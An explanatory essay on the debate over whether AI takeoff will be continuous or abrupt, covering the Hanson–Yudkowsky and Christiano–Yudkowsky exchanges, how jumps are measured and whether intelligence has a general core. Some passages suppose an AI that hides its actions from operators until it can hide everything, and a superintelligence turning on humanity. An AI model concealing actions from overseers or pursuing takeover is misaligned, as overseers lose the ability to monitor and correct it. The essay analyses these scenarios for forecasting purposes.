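# Why people still disagree about whether AI progress will be continuous or abrupt

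## The dispute and the people in it

In discussions of artificial intelligence, *takeoff* means the period when AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Since 2008, a fairly small group of people who take that prospect seriously has argued about how abrupt it would be. The continuity camp expects each large advance to follow slightly smaller ones. Its best-known members are Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend). The discontinuity camp expects a sudden gain in capability around the arrival of general intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, has defended that view the longest. His colleague Nate Soares shares it, and Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now studies how an AI might work like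 a brain, has reached it for different reasons.

Whether AI takeoff is gradual or abrupt affects how people should prepare, as the blogger Scott Alexander explains in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. If takeoff is gradual, governments and companies will see it coming, and researchers can test their safety methods on systems slightly below human level, but many competing actors will share control over the result, with the usual confusion. If takeoff is abrupt, there will be little warning, and safety methods will have to be ready before anyone can test them, though whoever reaches advanced AI first would have a great deal of control. People who expect a gradual takeoff therefore have more reason to work on policy and institutions, while those who expect an abrupt one have more reason to get the technical details right in advance.

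### Terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, here means AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work, though writers differ on how much it must be able to do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, defines it as systems that match or beat humans at most economically valuable work in many different fields. Tom Davidson, in a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, defines it as AI that could readily perform about 100 percent of cognitive tasks. A forecaster with a less demanding definition starts measuring takeoff earlier, and so finds a longer takeoff in the same events. Superintelligence is a further stage, in which AI is much better than the best humans at almost every intellectual task.

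The debate began with the idea of recursive self-improvement. The mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that a machine more intelligent than its makers would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better one, which could do the same in turn. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky defines recursive self-improvement more narrowly, as an AI rewriting its own cognitive algorithms, so that the system doing the improving is also the one being improved. He uses a bond to explain the difference this makes. If an investor keeps the investment constant and spends the returns, the total returns rise in a straight line, *y* = *mt*. If the investor uses the returns to buy more bonds, growth is proportional to the amount already there, d*y*/d*t* = *my*, which gives the exponential curve of compound interest.

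Members of both camps expect AI to help build better AI. Such compounding progress can still be continuous, because an exponential curve is smooth however steep it gets. Yudkowsky makes the stronger claim that this loop will either fizzle out or run away, with very little room between the two.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2008

The first long exchange took place on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog that Hanson and Yudkowsky then shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts and comments, along with a live debate from 2011. ("Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for the sound of an AI's runaway improvement.) Hanson opened in November 2008 with an imaginary firm called UberTool, which plans to use its own tools to improve them in private until it can suddenly dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case that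 Hanson knew was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, whose team first showed the public a computer mouse in 1968 but lost most of its funding within a few years. Hanson asked why, if nobody would believe UberTool could succeed, anyone should believe that a single AI or a small team of AIs could do the same thing.

Yudkowsky found the comparison with Engelbart astonishing, because Engelbart's tools did not change the brains of the people who used them. He argued that through nearly all of human history, people have improved their sciences and machines while their brains stayed the same. If an AI could redesign itself, the intelligence making the improvements would also improve, so he thought past growth rates would be a poor guide. Progress would then be gradual only if returns diminished at exactly the right rate, which he thought unlikely. His second reason does not depend on self-improvement.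 Humans differ rather little from chimpanzees in gross brain anatomy but enormously in what they can do, which suggested to him, "lightly", that general intelligence may have a threshold.

Hanson himself predicted a sharp acceleration, based on the economics of growth and a short list of earlier transitions (animal brains, humans, farming, industry), after each of which growth had settled into a much faster mode. He estimated that another such transition would take a few years at most and would leave the economy doubling every week to every month. He guessed that emulations (software copies of particular human brains) would arrive before hand-coded AI. But he denied that one system would outrun everybody else. He thought innovation comes from thousands of small insights that accumulate across a large community of builders and users, and that a lone project cannot do without that community.

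On 18 November 2008 Hanson tried to state exactly where he and Yudkowsky disagreed. They agreed that machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact and risk, and that it would more likely than not appear within a century. Their largest disagreement, he thought, was over the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go "suddenly and without warning" from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put this chance below 1 percent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent, which probably understated Yudkowsky's view. In their live debate in 2011, Yudkowsky said there was very strong reason to expect an intelligence explosion in one place, while Hanson said the chance was small but that somebody ought to be working on it.

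Hanson and Yudkowsky also had some trouble agreeing on how fast the disputed event would be. In December 2008 Hanson summed up the opposing view as growth from unimportant to world-conquering within roughly a week, which he put at over twenty orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky replied that this did not sound right, since it might take some years to push an AI up to the critical point. The next day he wrote that his argument would still hold if the foom lasted two years. The discontinuity camp's case therefore requires a point after which the AI's capability far exceeds what earlier progress had led people to expect, but it does not depend on this happening within a week.

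The popular image of the debate is an extreme scenario that Yudkowsky, borrowing somebody else's phrase, called "a brain in a box in a basement". In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes describes it as a small team building a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or perhaps months, with very little computing power. He expects the abrupt gain to come from a kind of AI that nobody has built yet, not from a larger version of today's language models.

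### Christiano, 2018

Over the following decade machine learning advanced much faster than brain emulation, which made Hanson's scenario look less relevant. Christiano, then at OpenAI, took up the case for continuity. His argument in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) doesn't depend on emulations or a theory of the firm. He argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to make than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AGI before anybody builds AGI. The slightly worse AI would already transform the world, with economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great as the better AI would bring. He concludes that incredibly powerful AI will arrive in a world that very powerful AI has already transformed.

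Christiano called this "slow takeoff", but he expected AI's large effects to start sooner than in a fast takeoff, because weaker systems would already have them. The name has misled people into thinking he expected AI to matter later, or less. He predicted that world output, which now takes about 25 years to double, would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, so he is a leader of the continuity camp only in comparison with people who think a fast takeoff is more likely.

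Christiano's grounds also differ from Hanson's. He disagreed with many of Hanson's more detailed claims about how messy minds are and how many parts they have, and thought they distracted from the stronger argument, which is about incentives. Developers try to make AI useful, so if some easy change would make a product ten times better, one of them will already have made it. This leaves no large, easy gains for a single project to make all at once.

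### The conversations of 2021

In September 2021 Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, asked Yudkowsky to respond to Christiano's essay. Yudkowsky went through it section by section in a chat channel, then argued with Christiano directly. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy who had forecast when transformative AI would arrive by estimating the computing power needed to train it, joined the later discussions and argued mostly on Christiano's side. Ngo's own exchange with Yudkowsky was largely about whether a capable AI must behave like an agent with goals. MIRI published the transcripts late that year.

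Yudkowsky's main complaint was that Christiano had described the opposing view wrongly. Christiano wrote as if believers in fast takeoff expected economic growth to leap from 3 percent a year to 3,000 percent. Yudkowsky's central forecast was instead that growth would stay near 5 percent a year, and then a superintelligent AI would kill everyone within seconds.

Yudkowsky did not dispute that every invention has precursors. An hour before the first nuclear pile reached criticality, there was a pile that was almost critical, but it was no use as a power source. He therefore rejected Christiano's second premise, arguing that a system with 95 percent of the technology may have less than 10 percent of the effect. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he also expected regulation to hide some progress. An AI would not need regulators' approval to wipe out humanity, but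 it would need approval to drive cars. Even if AI becomes able to drive some years before it wipes out humanity, regulators may keep those cars off the road for longer than that, so the economic statistics would show little.

This last point would hold even if Christiano were right about the technology. Capability could rise smoothly in the laboratory while its effects on the world stayed small and then arrived all at once. The two men therefore disagreed about both how effort relates to capability and how capability relates to impact. The argument in the 2018 essay holds only if both relationships are fairly smooth.

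### What both camps accept

Nobody in these exchanges expects AI to reach human level and then improve slowly for generations. Hanson forecast an economy that doubles monthly or faster. Christiano accepts that powerful AI will be used to develop better AI and that this leads to runaway growth. He has said that his main disagreement with believers in fast takeoff is about what happens before superintelligence exists. Many people outside the debate would reject the premise the two camps share, and the camps' arguments against each other do little to support it.

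The difference between Christiano and Yudkowsky is easiest to see in what they expect of the last few years before AI clearly surpasses humans. Christiano expects those years to be strange already, with AI earning enormous sums, growth visibly faster, and governments hardly able to miss the change. Yudkowsky thinks they may look fairly ordinary, with impressive products and an economy much like the one before. Hanson fits this contrast less neatly, since he also cared a good deal about who would gain. The motion at the 2011 debate was about whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would dominate more of the world than the first movers in farming and industry had. That question is separate from continuity, because a lead of a few months might still be decisive if everyone's AI is improving smoothly but very fast.

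### When AGI arrives is another question

How soon AGI will arrive and how suddenly it will arrive are separate questions, though they are easy to confuse. Even Hanson combined them in 2008, when he asked Yudkowsky to show that hand-coded AI would come soon *and* in the form of a single suddenly superpowerful system. According to *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander's review of the Open Philanthropy report, Davidson expects about three years to pass between AI that can do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. He expects significantly superhuman AI within another year. Someone who accepts this forecast and thinks AI will reach the 20 percent mark in 2027 expects AGI in 2030 and superhuman AI by 2031. That is very soon, but this person still belongs to the continuity camp, because they expect AI to pass through every stage in between. Someone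 who thinks AGI is fifty years off and depends on a discovery that will change everything within a month belongs to the discontinuity camp.

### Cruxes

Some of the disagreement is about words, as the competing definitions of AGI and of "slow" suggest. But Sarma and colleagues report that substantial disagreement remains when definitions and information are held constant, and that people with similar training, in the same organisations, looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. Explaining this requires looking for cruxes, which are beliefs that would change a person's conclusion if the person changed them.

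This is a stricter thing than an argument. People give many arguments for a view, and most of them could fail without the view going anywhere. Recursive self-improvement is a case in point. Yudkowsky called it the biggest and most interesting factor in a hard takeoff, and in the same sentence said that it was nowhere near being the only one. An opponent who refuted it completely would still face the argument from chimpanzees and humans, and the further possibility that an AI might suddenly get hold of far more computing power. A list of arguments for and against would record the refutation as a point scored, and Yudkowsky might not move at all. The most useful crux is one that both parties share, so that the same discovery would push one of them toward the other, whichever way it came out. Seven candidates have come up again and again since 2008:

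1. What counts as a jump, and on which measure?
2. Is intelligence one general ability or many separate ones?
3. Do AI methods improve through a few deep insights or through many small steps?
4. Is the better precedent human evolution or ordinary technology?
5. Should a forecaster extend measured trends or model what causes them?
6. Are current AI systems on the path to AGI?
7. Would automated AI research accelerate itself?

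## What counts as a jump

Forecasters measure takeoff either by what AI can do or by how much it changes the world. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* call these "capabilities takeoff speed" and "impact takeoff speed". Either way, they must also choose a scale, a starting point and a threshold. Two people who choose differently could agree about what will happen and still disagree about whether any of it counts as a jump.

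### Doublings of world output

Christiano's prediction in *Takeoff speeds* is also a test of impact. Takeoff is slow if a complete four-year doubling of world output comes before the first one-year doubling. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year (1.19⁴ ≈ 2), while doubling in one year takes 100 percent. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before the first two-year doubling.

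A takeoff that failed this test would have almost no precedent. In *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), AI Impacts, a group that gathers historical evidence for AI forecasting, searched estimates of gross world product for any time when output doubled in *n* years without having doubled earlier in 4*n* years or less. It found two. One was a doubling between 4000 and 3000 BC. The other, less certain because records are so sparse, came in the six thousand years before that, when farming began. The Industrial Revolution counts as slow under this test. In *Hyperbolic growth*, Christiano lists the successive doublings of world output since the year 0, which took 1,000, 600, 200, 100 and 40 years. Growth sped up enormously, but no doubling took less than a third as long as the one before it.

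AI's output can rise smoothly and still fail the test. Suppose the rest of the economy stays at 100 while AI's output grows tenfold every year. When AI produces 12.5, total output is 112.5. A year later AI produces 125 and the total is 225, exactly double, but before that year total output had grown by only an eighth. If AI's output instead triples every year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI produces 100. By then the total has risen from about 101 to 200 in four years, and a little ordinary growth elsewhere would make that a full doubling, which passes the test. So the test depends on how fast AI's share of the economy grows, as well as on whether anything breaks a trend.

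In the exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky was willing to be judged by the test if an AI consuming the solar system in a few days counted as the first one-year doubling. He was happy to argue that no four-year doubling would come before that. But caring about GDP still felt "pretty alien" to him. He thought world output was a poor thing to watch because it tends to return to its trend whatever happens, until an AI no longer needs the economy.

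### Years ahead of the trend

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) measures a jump by how many years early the progress arrived, which works for any technology with a record of past performance. The researchers calculate how long progress at the previous rate would have taken to get from the old record to the new one, then subtract the time that actually passed. If a quantity stood at 600 five years ago and was rising by 2 a year, a new record of 800 represents 100 years of progress in five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. They call a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and a longer one large. They call a discontinuity robust if, in a researcher's judgement, it clearly departs from a well-established trend.

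AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how the researchers collected around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped. They asked on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty, and searched Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs, then followed up the suggestions for which they could find data. Because this sample is far from random and favors technologies that seemed likely to have jumped, their results are something like an upper limit on how often technologies jump.

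Of the 38 trends that AI Impacts examined, 20 had at least one discontinuity of ten years or more and 15 had at least one of a hundred years or more. There were 39 large discontinuities in all, but the researchers judged only 14 of them robust, and ten events had produced those 14. One of the study's authors, Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes the ten:

- the Pyramid of Djoser, in about 2650 BC
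- the steamship *Great Eastern*
- the transatlantic telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866
- the Paris Gun, a German artillery piece of the First World War
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919
- the George Washington Bridge
- nuclear weapons
- the first intercontinental ballistic missile, in 1957
- a ceramic superconductor that works above 90 kelvin

Large robust jumps made up about 14 percent of the total progress in an average trend. Grace concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common". She also noticed that jumps tend to come with a lasting change of pace. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She had not checked this pattern carefully, but if it holds, a jump is a reason to expect more fast progress soon.

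Two of the 38 trends were about AI, and neither had a discontinuity of ten years or more. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other was the error rate in ImageNet, an image-recognition contest that the neural network AlexNet won in 2012. This evidence for continuity is weaker than it seems, because the researchers had only two years of earlier contest results to compare AlexNet with. A ten-year threshold is also very high for AI, though reasonable for bridges, since an AI system even four years ahead of the trend would astonish researchers.

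The choice of measure matters at least as much. Over about a thousand years, explosive power per unit of weight rose from half that of TNT to about twice that of TNT. The first nuclear weapons reached roughly 4,500 times that of TNT, a jump equal to about seven thousand years of progress at the earlier rate. But AI Impacts found no clear progress in explosive power per dollar. Similarly, the 1858 transatlantic telegraph cable carried a 98-word message in 16 hours, when the fastest ships took more than a week, but a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

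Jumps were most common in what the researchers call product features, which are desirable but not the main purpose of the work, such as the size of a ship. These trends averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, and the rest averaged 0.7. That fits Christiano's argument that developers leave few easy gains in whatever they are trying hardest to improve, though Grace lists the effect of effort among her unanswered questions.

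### The shape of the trend

Counting in years also requires deciding what the old trend was. Suppose a measure rises from 50 to 100 in ten years and then goes to 200 in one step. The first two data points fit a straight line, an exponential curve and a hyperbola equally well. On the straight line, the measure was gaining 5 a year, so the step is worth 20 years of progress. On the exponential curve, it was doubling every ten years, so the step is worth 10. On the hyperbola, where each doubling takes half as long as the last, the step is worth 5. If the step took a year, AI Impacts' method subtracts that year and leaves 19, 9 or 4, and only the first is above the ten-year threshold.

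The number of jumps in ship size depends on the curve assumed. AI Impacts normally assumes a straight line or an exponential, and on that assumption the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships had eleven discontinuities between 1637 and 1876. If the trend is a hyperbola, the same ships had none. The *Great Eastern*, a civilian ship that weighed about five times as much as any before it, was about 400 years early on an exponential trend and 11 or 13 years early on the hyperbola. A curve that removes a jump may still be a bad forecast, though. The hyperbola predicted infinitely large ships by the late 1860s, so no ship of any size could have been much more than a decade early. As far as Grace could tell, nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for another forty years.

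The same AI results can look like steady improvement or an explosion, depending on the scale used. The evaluation organisation METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that it can complete with a 50% success rate. When the horizon goes from four hours to eight, the gain in hours equals all previous progress, but on a logarithmic scale it is the same size as any earlier doubling. There is no agreed unit of capability that would show which scale is right.

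### Time to superintelligence, and technology per year

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), defined takeoff speed as the time from AGI to superintelligence. According to AI Impacts, his slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. What Christiano calls a slow takeoff would be moderate in Bostrom's categories.

Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, objects that AGI and superintelligence are "very slippery" terms. She adds that people who expect AGI within a year or two disproportionately have a milder version in mind, so they start measuring takeoff from an earlier point. It is also hard to say how far an intelligence exceeds human level without naming something it could do.

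Cotra therefore proposes to measure progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft, against its average pace over the last twenty years or so. She asks how many years of progress at that pace these fields would make in each calendar year after AI became able to do all their scientists' intellectual work, say in 2028. In the classic fast takeoff, AI improves its own software for some months while physical technology hardly changes, and then produces centuries' worth of inventions in months, weeks or days. In the slow version, AI cannot improve itself that quickly until robots and factories are automated too, so physical technology speeds up earlier and more gradually, though the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. She suspects that most people who doubt AI could cause human extinction expect only a modest speed-up, or just enough help to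 keep science at its present pace.

This is useful because it relates to what people fear or hope for. A six-month lead in AI would gain a country little if technology moved at twice its present pace, but could put it centuries ahead in weapons if Cotra's fast picture is right. But the unit is again a year of progress at an earlier rate, so someone still has to decide what counts as a year of progress in batteries, and whether to measure it on a linear or an exponential trend.

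The same history can count as a jump under one of these definitions and not under another. Imagine that AI matches human researchers in January 2030, improves a little every week, and is superintelligent by November. World output grows by 5 percent that year, and physical technology advances at its usual pace. In 2031 the AI designs and builds new industries, and world output doubles within the year.

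| Measure | Result for this history |
|---|---|
| Doublings of world output | Fast: no four-year doubling comes before the one-year doubling |
| Years ahead of trend, on a weekly test of AI ability | No jump: each score is close to what the previous weeks predicted |
| Time from AGI to superintelligence | Ten months, which is moderate on Bostrom's scale |
| Physical technology per calendar year | About one year of progress in 2030, then a great many in 2031 |

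The reverse can also happen. In his comments on Christiano's essay, Yudkowsky sketched a scenario in which somebody uses a fairly crude language model on Twitter to persuade voters and politicians to open their borders and allow more housing. World output doubles in four years as a result. Then somebody builds real AGI and the world ends. This scenario meets Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, but the earlier growth makes no difference to anything Yudkowsky was worried about.

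### Steep but continuous

Progress can be fast without being discontinuous. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is very steep even though points a millimetre apart are at nearly the same height. In mathematics, a quantity changes continuously if its change over an interval shrinks to nothing as the interval does. An economy that doubles every week meets that condition, and so does an explosion if time is measured finely enough. The mathematical definition therefore can't separate the two camps, so the useful definitions compare a new result with the trend before it.

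Christiano told Yudkowsky that if some AI could improve itself to the point of taking over the world in a day, then years earlier there was a system that could have done it in a month, and that earlier system would have taken over first. His claim allows takeoff to be very fast, but it rules out an AI much better than every earlier one.

### When smooth inputs give abrupt results

Yudkowsky answered that a small change in a system can make a huge difference to what it does. His example is a nuclear chain reaction, in which the multiplication factor is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. If the reaction starts with a thousand neutrons, the expected number after 10,000 generations is less than one with a factor of 0.999 and about 22 million with a factor of 1.001. An engineer could raise the factor from 0.999 to 1.001 as gradually as they liked.

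A test score can behave similarly simply because the task has many steps. Suppose a model must get all twenty steps of a task right. If it gets each step right 70 percent of the time, it completes the task less than once in a thousand attempts. At 90 percent it succeeds about 12 percent of the time, and at 99 percent about 82 percent of the time. Computing power and reliability on single steps might both rise steadily over several years while the score on the whole task goes from almost zero to very good. In *takes on takeoff*, the AI researcher Leo Gao accepts that continuous changes in inputs such as computing power or investment can cause jumps downstream, but he does not think this is what people really disagree about.

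One clear example of a jump is the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing. Passenger liners had improved it slowly for about eighty years. Aeroplanes were improving more quickly, but they couldn't affect the record until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. By 1919 a modified bomber had the range, and it averaged about four times the liners' speed. The record jumped because years of ordinary progress in aeroplanes affected it all at once. Grace estimates that if the Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane could have flown that far, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships.

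The intercontinental missile was similar, except that physics nearly guaranteed the jump. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so to cross the Atlantic it must travel at around 7,000 knots, far faster than any aeroplane of the 1950s. Grace points out that someone tracking rocket speeds could have predicted the jump. A jump on one measure need not surprise someone who is tracking another, but this helps the continuity camp only if somebody is tracking the right one.

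### Choosing the measure in advance

Yudkowsky argued that whatever happens, people will be able to look back, find earlier systems that resembled the final one, and say that it was not unprecedented. AlphaGo, the Go program from the AI company DeepMind, contained only a little new technology, but he thought its strength at Go did not follow smoothly from that of earlier programs. When Christiano asked whether they could at least measure how fast AI was improving from year to year, Yudkowsky said, "What would even be the Y-axis on that graph?"

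Christiano suggested several measures. One was the computing power that a given task requires, which falls as methods improve. Another was the quality of the results, or the revenue, that developers get from a fixed amount of resources. For Go, he would track how Elo, a rating calculated from wins and losses, rose with time or research spending. Yudkowsky thought the computing power required for a task would be "cool to measure" but not obviously relevant to anything important. Christiano later suggested that the hard part might be combining many tasks into one measure that people care about. Yudkowsky agreed "up to a point", but wondered whether even Elo would still measure the same thing among a handful of programs playing far above human level. Christiano accepted that Elo was very unreliable at that level.

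Choosing measures in hindsight can't explain every smooth trend. A Swedish association was rating chess programs in the 1980s, decades before anyone used the ratings to argue about takeoff, and Christiano published his test of world output before there was any result to fit it to. The researchers at AI Impacts did choose their measures afterwards, but they were looking for jumps, so hindsight should have led them to find too many rather than too few. But Yudkowsky's objection doesn't depend on anyone choosing measures dishonestly, because a measure chosen honestly decades ago can show a smooth trend and still have little to do with whatever makes an AI dangerous.

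Measures that people already follow can also give different results. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, fitted curves to four measures: an index that combines many benchmarks, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Progress on the first three had accelerated, and the best fit used a separate line for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering and first appeared in 2024. Those models showed a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best.

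The difference between WeirdML and the other measures may be real. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, while the others lean towards programming and mathematics, where companies can check answers automatically and so train models more easily. The difference may also be partly due to limited data, since Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models. Either way, whether AI progress jumped in 2024 depends on the measure, and even on the first three, several smoothly accelerating curves fitted the data about as well as a jump did.

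### What agreed definitions would settle

Gao thinks people could avoid much of the trouble by listing what they care about. He mostly worries that safety methods that work before a jump may fail after it. He also worries that researchers will feel safe when they should not, and that there will be little or no time between a first warning and disaster. He argues that two people who agreed on such a list would no longer need to agree on the word "discontinuity".

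Agreed definitions would remove some of the dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano. Christiano had written that slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner. Yudkowsky called this "disingenuous", because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large effects to come later. The two claims can both be true, since Yudkowsky was counting from today and Christiano was counting back from the arrival of superintelligence. Fixed definitions would also settle whether nuclear weapons were a jump (in power per kilogram, they were) and whether going from partial to full automation in three years is slow.

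Christiano and Yudkowsky could calculate every measure in this section from the same data, get the same numbers, and still expect different things from the next system, because they disagree about whether general intelligence has a core that an AI could suddenly acquire. Christiano expects the AI that could take over the world to belong to a family of systems that already earn trillions of dollars, and expects older members of that family to do practically the same things somewhat more slowly. Yudkowsky thinks it could be a strange prototype from the edge of the field. It might be the first system to keep improving as its makers add computing power, or the first to reach what he calls "the real core of generality". Christiano said he didn't believe any of these accounts, and complained that they led to few advance predictions that differed from his own.

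## Whether intelligence is one general ability or many separate ones

Yudkowsky thinks intelligence has a "core of generality", a compact ability to reason that works on almost any subject. In his view, people can do physics, run a business and learn to sail mainly because they have this one ability, and an AI that lacks it will be weak in most fields however many separate tricks it knows. Hanson doubts that such a core exists. He thinks intelligence is mostly a large stock of skills, tools and knowledge that people and societies acquire a piece at a time.

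These two views lead to different forecasts. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of intellectual work, all of equal value. If each needs its own skill, and developers teach AI 20 skills a month, the share of work that AI can do rises by two percentage points a month. If all 1,000 depend on a single ability that AI lacks, the share stays near zero until AI gains that ability, then rises to nearly 100%.

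Most jobs need several skills, so an AI with nine of the ten skills a job requires may still be unable to do it. Progress across the economy stays smooth only if the missing skill differs from job to job. If AI lacked the same skill for most jobs, such as the ability to carry out a long plan, an AI that gained it could take over a great many jobs at once. Someone who rejects the idea of a core might therefore still expect a jump.

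### The case for a core

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares expects one ability to matter so much because he thinks good reasoning rests on a simple logical structure, so many different training tasks will teach an AI the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. He draws an analogy to arithmetic, where the same few laws apply when four people pool their bags of apples and divide them between two people as in every other such case. He also compares the structure of good reasoning to a well that a system slides into if its developers push it far enough.

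Nate Soares uses the term "sharp left turn" for a change in which an AI begins to work well in fields far outside its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, until it can threaten the whole world more or less alone. He doesn't think the AI would need to improve its own design, or to be specially trained for its greatest feats, since humans reached the moon without evolving for rocket engineering. His main worry is that the AI's abilities would carry over to these new fields without its good behaviour.

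Yudkowsky argues similarly in his exchange with Christiano. His main evidence is the gap between chimpanzees and humans, from which he concludes that there are "ways to eat whole swaths of domains at once".

### The case for many skills

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson takes the opposing view that the key to intelligence is having many tools, none of them fully general. He says most of the value in tools of any kind comes from the more specific ones, and he sees no reason to expect innovations in intelligence to be different.

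Hanson doubts the standard story of a local intelligence explosion because, if intelligence consists of thousands of specific tools, no single innovation can supply most of them. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes Hanson's description of that story, in which a small team with tiny resources finds one big innovation in the architecture of AI software and applies it to its own system.

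In *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion* (Hanson and Hanania, 2023), Hanson says that firms are already superintelligences of a kind, and that they improve only slowly. A firm can do things that none of its employees could do alone, so it is a fair example of intelligence made from many parts. But a firm can't redesign its employees' brains or make a thousand copies of its best engineer. Someone who believes intelligence has a core general ability would say that firms improve slowly because their employees' core ability stays the same.

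Christiano agrees with Hanson only in part. He expects developers to build weaker but useful versions of any powerful AI first. That could happen even if intelligence is one general ability rather than a collection of tools, as long as a weak version of that ability is useful.

### From a core to a jump

The argument that a core would lead to an abrupt gain can be set out in four premises and a conclusion:

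1. One compact ability accounts for most of what makes humans competent in so many fields.
2. An AI without this ability will be weak outside the tasks that its training covered, and will have little effect on the world.
3. The ability arrives whole, or passes through its partial forms too quickly for them to matter.
4. An AI that has the ability can master most fields quickly, without long experiments or the help of a large community.
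5. Therefore the first AI to gain the ability will far surpass every earlier system in many fields at once.

Hanson rejects premises 1 and 4, but premise 3 is the weakest, because an ability can be compact and still come in degrees. In arithmetic, for example, a child who has memorised every sum from 1 + 1 to 10 + 10 knows a hundred facts but can't add 27 and 58. Once the child learns to add column by column, carrying where necessary, they can in principle add numbers of any length. One short procedure has replaced an endless list of facts, much as Soares suggests.

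But the child may learn the procedure imperfectly. If she gets each column right 95 percent of the time, she has an even chance of getting a sum of about 13 columns right. At 99 percent, she has the same chance with about 69 columns, and at 99.9 percent, with about 690. She uses the same general method in each case, but the length of the sums she can do depends on how reliably she applies it. An AI might acquire general reasoning in the same way, with each version able to follow a longer argument or adapt to a less familiar problem than the one before.

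Soares accepts that a system can fall part of the way into the well. He says it doesn't have to fall very far to do impressive things, and that humans, though far more capable than chimpanzees, are still a long way from ideal reasoners. If humans are only part of the way down, an AI could be too, at least for a time. Soares therefore needs to claim that AI will pass through the weaker stages too quickly for anyone to make much use of them. The comparison with a well makes this easy to imagine, but it doesn't show whether AI would pass through those stages in a week or ten years.

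Yudkowsky argues that a nearly finished technology may have very little effect. In his example, an AI that can hide 95 percent of its actions from its operators will do nothing suspicious, to avoid being caught, until it is certain it can hide everything. He and Christiano also discuss AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. Its second version was good enough to start replacing other methods, but the first was not. Yudkowsky also asks where to find an earlier company with 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value.

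The Amazon example is weaker than it looks. A large shop attracts customers and suppliers partly by being large, so a rival with nearly the same ideas could fail for reasons unrelated to intelligence. The AlphaFold example does show that a modest improvement can make a system good enough that people want to use it, but that threshold was specific to predicting protein shapes. To jump ahead in many fields at once, an AI would have to pass many such thresholds at about the same time. A core that arrived suddenly would explain why it did, but that is what premise 3 was supposed to establish.

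### The village idiot and Einstein

In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that in everyday life people imagine a scale of intelligence running from the "village idiot" to Einstein. He instead drew a much longer line, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end. The line continued far to the right, towards minds such as a "Jupiter Brain", a planet-sized computer.

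Distances on this scale represent differences in brain design. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and Yudkowsky thought they might differ only by minor genetic "engine tweaks". He thought the difference between either of them and a chimpanzee was far greater. When he showed the diagram at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter said Einstein should be way off on the right.

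Hofstadter's objection makes sense if the scale measures what people can achieve. Two brains can have nearly the same parts and produce very different work. A commenter on the essay, bob unwin9, suggested one reason. Almost everyone learns a native language and a basic understanding of other people without formal teaching, but the best reasoners may also depend on skills their culture developed over a long time. If so, part of the distance between Einstein and the village idiot comes from learning, which a drawing of brain designs doesn't show.

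Many readers inferred from the diagram that AI would pass very quickly from the village idiot's level to Einstein's. The diagram has no axis for time, so this inference depends on assuming that the effort needed to improve an AI is roughly proportional to the difference between the corresponding human brains.

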